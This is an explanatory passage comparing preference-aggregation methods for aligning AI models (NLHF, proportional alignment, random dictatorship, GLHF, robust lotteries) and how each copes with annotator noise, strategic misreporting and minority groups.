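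Near ties make the result fragile, but a KL penalty softens the jump. With two responses and a starting model that produces them equally often, the formula for π gives

π(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − 1/2)/λ)),

where w is the win rate of a over b. At λ = 0.05, a fall in w from 51 to 49 per cent reduces the probability of a only from 55 to 45 per cent. Without the penalty, it would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

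Because of the penalty, constant flips do affect the result. Flips at rate ε multiply every margin by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect on NLHF as dividing λ by 1 − 2ε, so the AI moves less than it should. A developer who knows ε can cancel the flips exactly, for any number of responses, by multiplying λ by 1 − 2ε, but no such correction exists for RLHF.

Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies of a response, but Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy can affect the lottery however close it is. Suppose a beats b 50.1 per cent of the time. A developer adds a′, a light edit of a that beats a 50.1 per cent of the time but loses to b 50.1 per cent of the time. The lottery always chooses a when only a and b are available, but adding a′ creates a cycle, and the lottery then chooses b a third of the time.

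### Giving each view a share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that both methods can ignore a minority of 49 per cent. They want the AI to produce each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but it requires first-choice shares, which win rates do not determine.

Win rates do set an upper limit on those shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every other response, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate. If u(y) is the lowest win rate of y, the method sets

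π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the five-voter election, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c. They add up to 1, so the method gives exactly the probabilities of random dictatorship. When the lowest win rates add up to S, each response gets at least 1/S of its proportional share. A developer can calculate S from the data. Kim and colleagues prove that with m responses, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee more than 2/m of the proportional share in every electorate.

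The theory assumes that annotators report their rankings without error. If they make mistakes, a response wins some comparisons even against one that everyone prefers, so it can get a share of the output. In the five-voter example, if people reverse one answer in five, the lowest win rates become 0.56, 0.44 and 0.2. Response c then gets 17 per cent of the output, although everyone prefers b to it.

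The leak is worse with a long list. In the earlier example with one good option and 100 weak ones, the good option wins 20 out of 21 comparisons with each of the others. The proportional method gives it a probability of

(20/21) / (20/21 + 100 × 1/21) = 20/120 ≈ 17 per cent,

which is exactly what random dictatorship gave it. More annotators would not help, since these are the expected win rates.

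Kim and colleagues also offer a way to favour stronger responses by multiplying each u(y) by e^(κu(y)). At κ = 0 the rule is proportional, and as κ grows it approaches minimax, which always chooses a Condorcet winner. Setting κ to 5 raises the good option's probability from 17 to 95 per cent. But it also turns a true 60:40 split between two responses into 80:20, because the adjustment treats a minority's preference the same way as noise.

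A test of the proportional method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films chosen by RLHF and NLHF won 78 and 77 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but both methods gave some groups' favourites no probability. At κ = 0, the proportional method's choices won 60 per cent, but every film got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share.

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. With the proportional method, its answers won 62 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, against 86 per cent with DPO. Even so, the worst-served colour got only 9 per cent of its proportional share. In a second test, which used general instructions and responses that differed in style, the win rates were 84 per cent for the proportional method and 85 per cent for DPO. The worst-served style got 50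 per cent of its share under the proportional method and 38 per cent under DPO. GPT-4.1 simulated the preferences and classified the responses in the second test, which Kim and colleagues say added noise to the measurements.

### Drawing an annotator

If the developer knows which annotator gave each answer, random dictatorship itself becomes possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider an AI that chooses between two responses to each question. They describe responses by features and assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

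The AI's effect on people then reduces to a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is calculated by taking the probability that the AI chooses the first response, subtracting one half, multiplying by the difference between the two responses on that feature, and averaging over all questions. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature.

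Under random dictatorship, the average effect is the average of the effects that each annotator would choose. As in an election, no one can gain by lying. The developer doesn't have to store a separate model for each annotator, because a single set of model parameters can give each person the same average welfare as the lottery over annotators, or come as close as the developer likes. This single model may still answer individual questions differently from the lottery.

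Like random dictatorship, a majority vote on each question is strategyproof here. Gibbard's theorem does not exclude it because the theorem requires some preferences that cannot arise when utilities are weighted sums of features.

Whether label noise affects the AI's output depends on how the developer learns what each annotator wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in this setting, pooled RLHF has the same effect on average as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that person's noisy answer. The result assumes that training and use involve the same mix of questions, and that the AI chooses responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the higher-scoring one. On a single question where everyone prefers y but errs one time in five, the AI would therefore choose y only 80 per cent of the time.

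Their random dictatorship instead estimates each annotator's preferences first, then follows the estimate without adding noise. If a person answers the same question nine times with a 20 per cent error rate, the majority answer is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, so random dictatorship passes on a 2 per cent error instead of 20 per cent. Asking different questions can also reduce the error if the features capture what people care about.

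The rule can still lose almost all the available welfare when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority weakly disagrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and AI responses, and the rule lost only a limited share of welfare there. Some of the 2,387 annotators who provided the AI-response data would have been better off with an AI that chose at random than with one trained by RLHF, random dictatorship or direct maximisation of average utility.

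A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for every annotator, but this lowers average welfare somewhat. The drop came mainly from a few people whose minimum was hard to meet. Noise is a particular concern here because a person whose preferences look extreme may have given too few answers for a good estimate.

### Annotators who misreport on purpose

Some annotators may give false answers to pull the AI towards their own views. In the film test, Kim and colleagues let one group misreport and measured how much more often the AI chose that group's favourite. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with κ = 1. With κ = 0, a group that makes up a share s of the population can, in the worst case, raise its favourite's probability to (1 + s)/2, which is 60 per cent for a group with 20 per cent of the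 population.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer already has each person's reported preferences. They contrast this with work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study annotators who manipulate noisy comparisons and propose an approximately strategyproof method called Median-of-MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes a person's answers most probable.

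A median resists exaggeration better than an average. If five annotators' estimated weights on brevity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last annotator exaggerates until the estimate reaches 50, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The median limits the damage equally well when an annotator is honest but their estimated weight is wildly inaccurate.

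The median is more sensitive to estimation errors when annotators split almost evenly. If 51 annotators have a weight of 1 and 50 have a weight of −1, the median is 1, but an error that reverses one estimate in the larger group changes it to −1. The developer also needs enough answers from each annotator to estimate each weight separately.

### Guarantees for each group

NLHF's guarantee covers average utility across all users, so NLHF can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list. Training a separate AI for each group would be enough if the groups didn't overlap, but a user who is both older and an expert can receive only one answer.

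The GLHF method keeps one lottery over responses for each group. Each user receives a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries. After she compares two responses, each of those lotteries shifts towards the winner, and a group gains weight if its lottery did better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

With enough data, each group gets at least 1/K of the average utility of its best single lottery. A group whose members nearly agree does better. Let R be the average gap between the utility a member gets from her favourite response and what she would get from the group's best permitted lottery. The group loses at most (K − 1)R, which is about 0.03 when β = 5 and R = 0.02.

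Small groups require a larger dataset, because the sampling error depends on the number of comparisons from each group. For a group with 1 per cent of users, the dataset must be ten times as large as for a group with 10 per cent. The developer can reduce the amount of data needed by including in each comparison a response that the current policy is likely to give. With ten responses, the guarantee then requires a fifth as many comparisons.

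Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person and, in each run, measured distortion for the worst-served group relative to that group's best permitted lottery.

| Method | Coffee, no noise | Coffee, β = 4 | AI answers, no noise | AI answers, β = 4 |
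|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |

Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF was worse for the worst-served group than no training. The AI answers were six explanations of why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 different personas, so those results are weaker evidence about people. In the coffee test, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse at β = 0.5 than serving coffees at random, because each answer contained so little information.

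Training with known groups can protect people whose answers are noisier. In the earlier vote between a park and a library, one group's errors turned its 55 per cent majority into a recorded minority. If annotators made the same errors about two AI responses, NLHF without a penalty would give everybody the smaller group's favourite. If the developer knows the two groups, GLHF can give each what it prefers, because the noisier group still picks its own favourite 80 per cent of the time. GLHF cannot do this for a group the developer has not listed, and the developer must know a user's groups both in training and in use.

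### Ranking AI models

Lotteries can also replace the single ranking on a leaderboard. The models with positive probability then form an unordered top tier. Khalaf and colleagues apply their robust lotteries here by dividing the votes into groups and allowing up to a share ρ of the total weight to move between them. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects against every possible mix of groups. Linear programming can find the lottery quickly.

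The LMArena test grouped votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. For the five pairs of models that divided voters most, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite majorities 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The robust lottery also raised the lowest group win rate on HUMAINE, a set of comparisons here divided by voters' ethnic group.

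Companies cannot lower their competitors' probabilities on this kind of leaderboard by adding weaker versions of their own models. If a new version does no better than the original against any opponent, adding it leaves the probabilities of all other companies' models unchanged.

A suitable ρ can also cover noise that differs between groups. In the earlier example, English speakers cast 55 per cent of the votes and reversed one answer in five, while Spanish speakers made no errors. To undo those reversals, an analyst would have to raise the English speakers' weight to 67 per cent. Any ρ above about 0.12 covers this case.

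Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for choosing ρ from the number of votes. It allows for uncertainty about the size of each group but takes the win rates within each group as known. If noise reverses a majority inside every group, changing the groups' weights cannot restore the original majority.

### What each method needs

The first two methods can use anonymous answers. The others need a label that links each answer to a person or a group.

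| Method | What it needs from annotators | Noise that harms it most |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Comparisons that cover every pair of responses | Noise that moves a win rate across one half, as Mallows noise can |
| Population-proportional alignment | The same comparisons | Any errors that give weak responses some wins, especially on a long list |
| Random dictatorship with fitted preferences | Enough answers from each identified person | Errors in estimates based on few answers |
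| Median of estimates | Enough answers from each identified person | Errors in a few estimates when annotators split almost evenly |
| GLHF | One comparison per person, plus group membership | Heavy noise in small groups, and different error rates within a group |
| Robust maximal lotteries | Comparisons with a group label | Noise that reverses majorities inside the groups |
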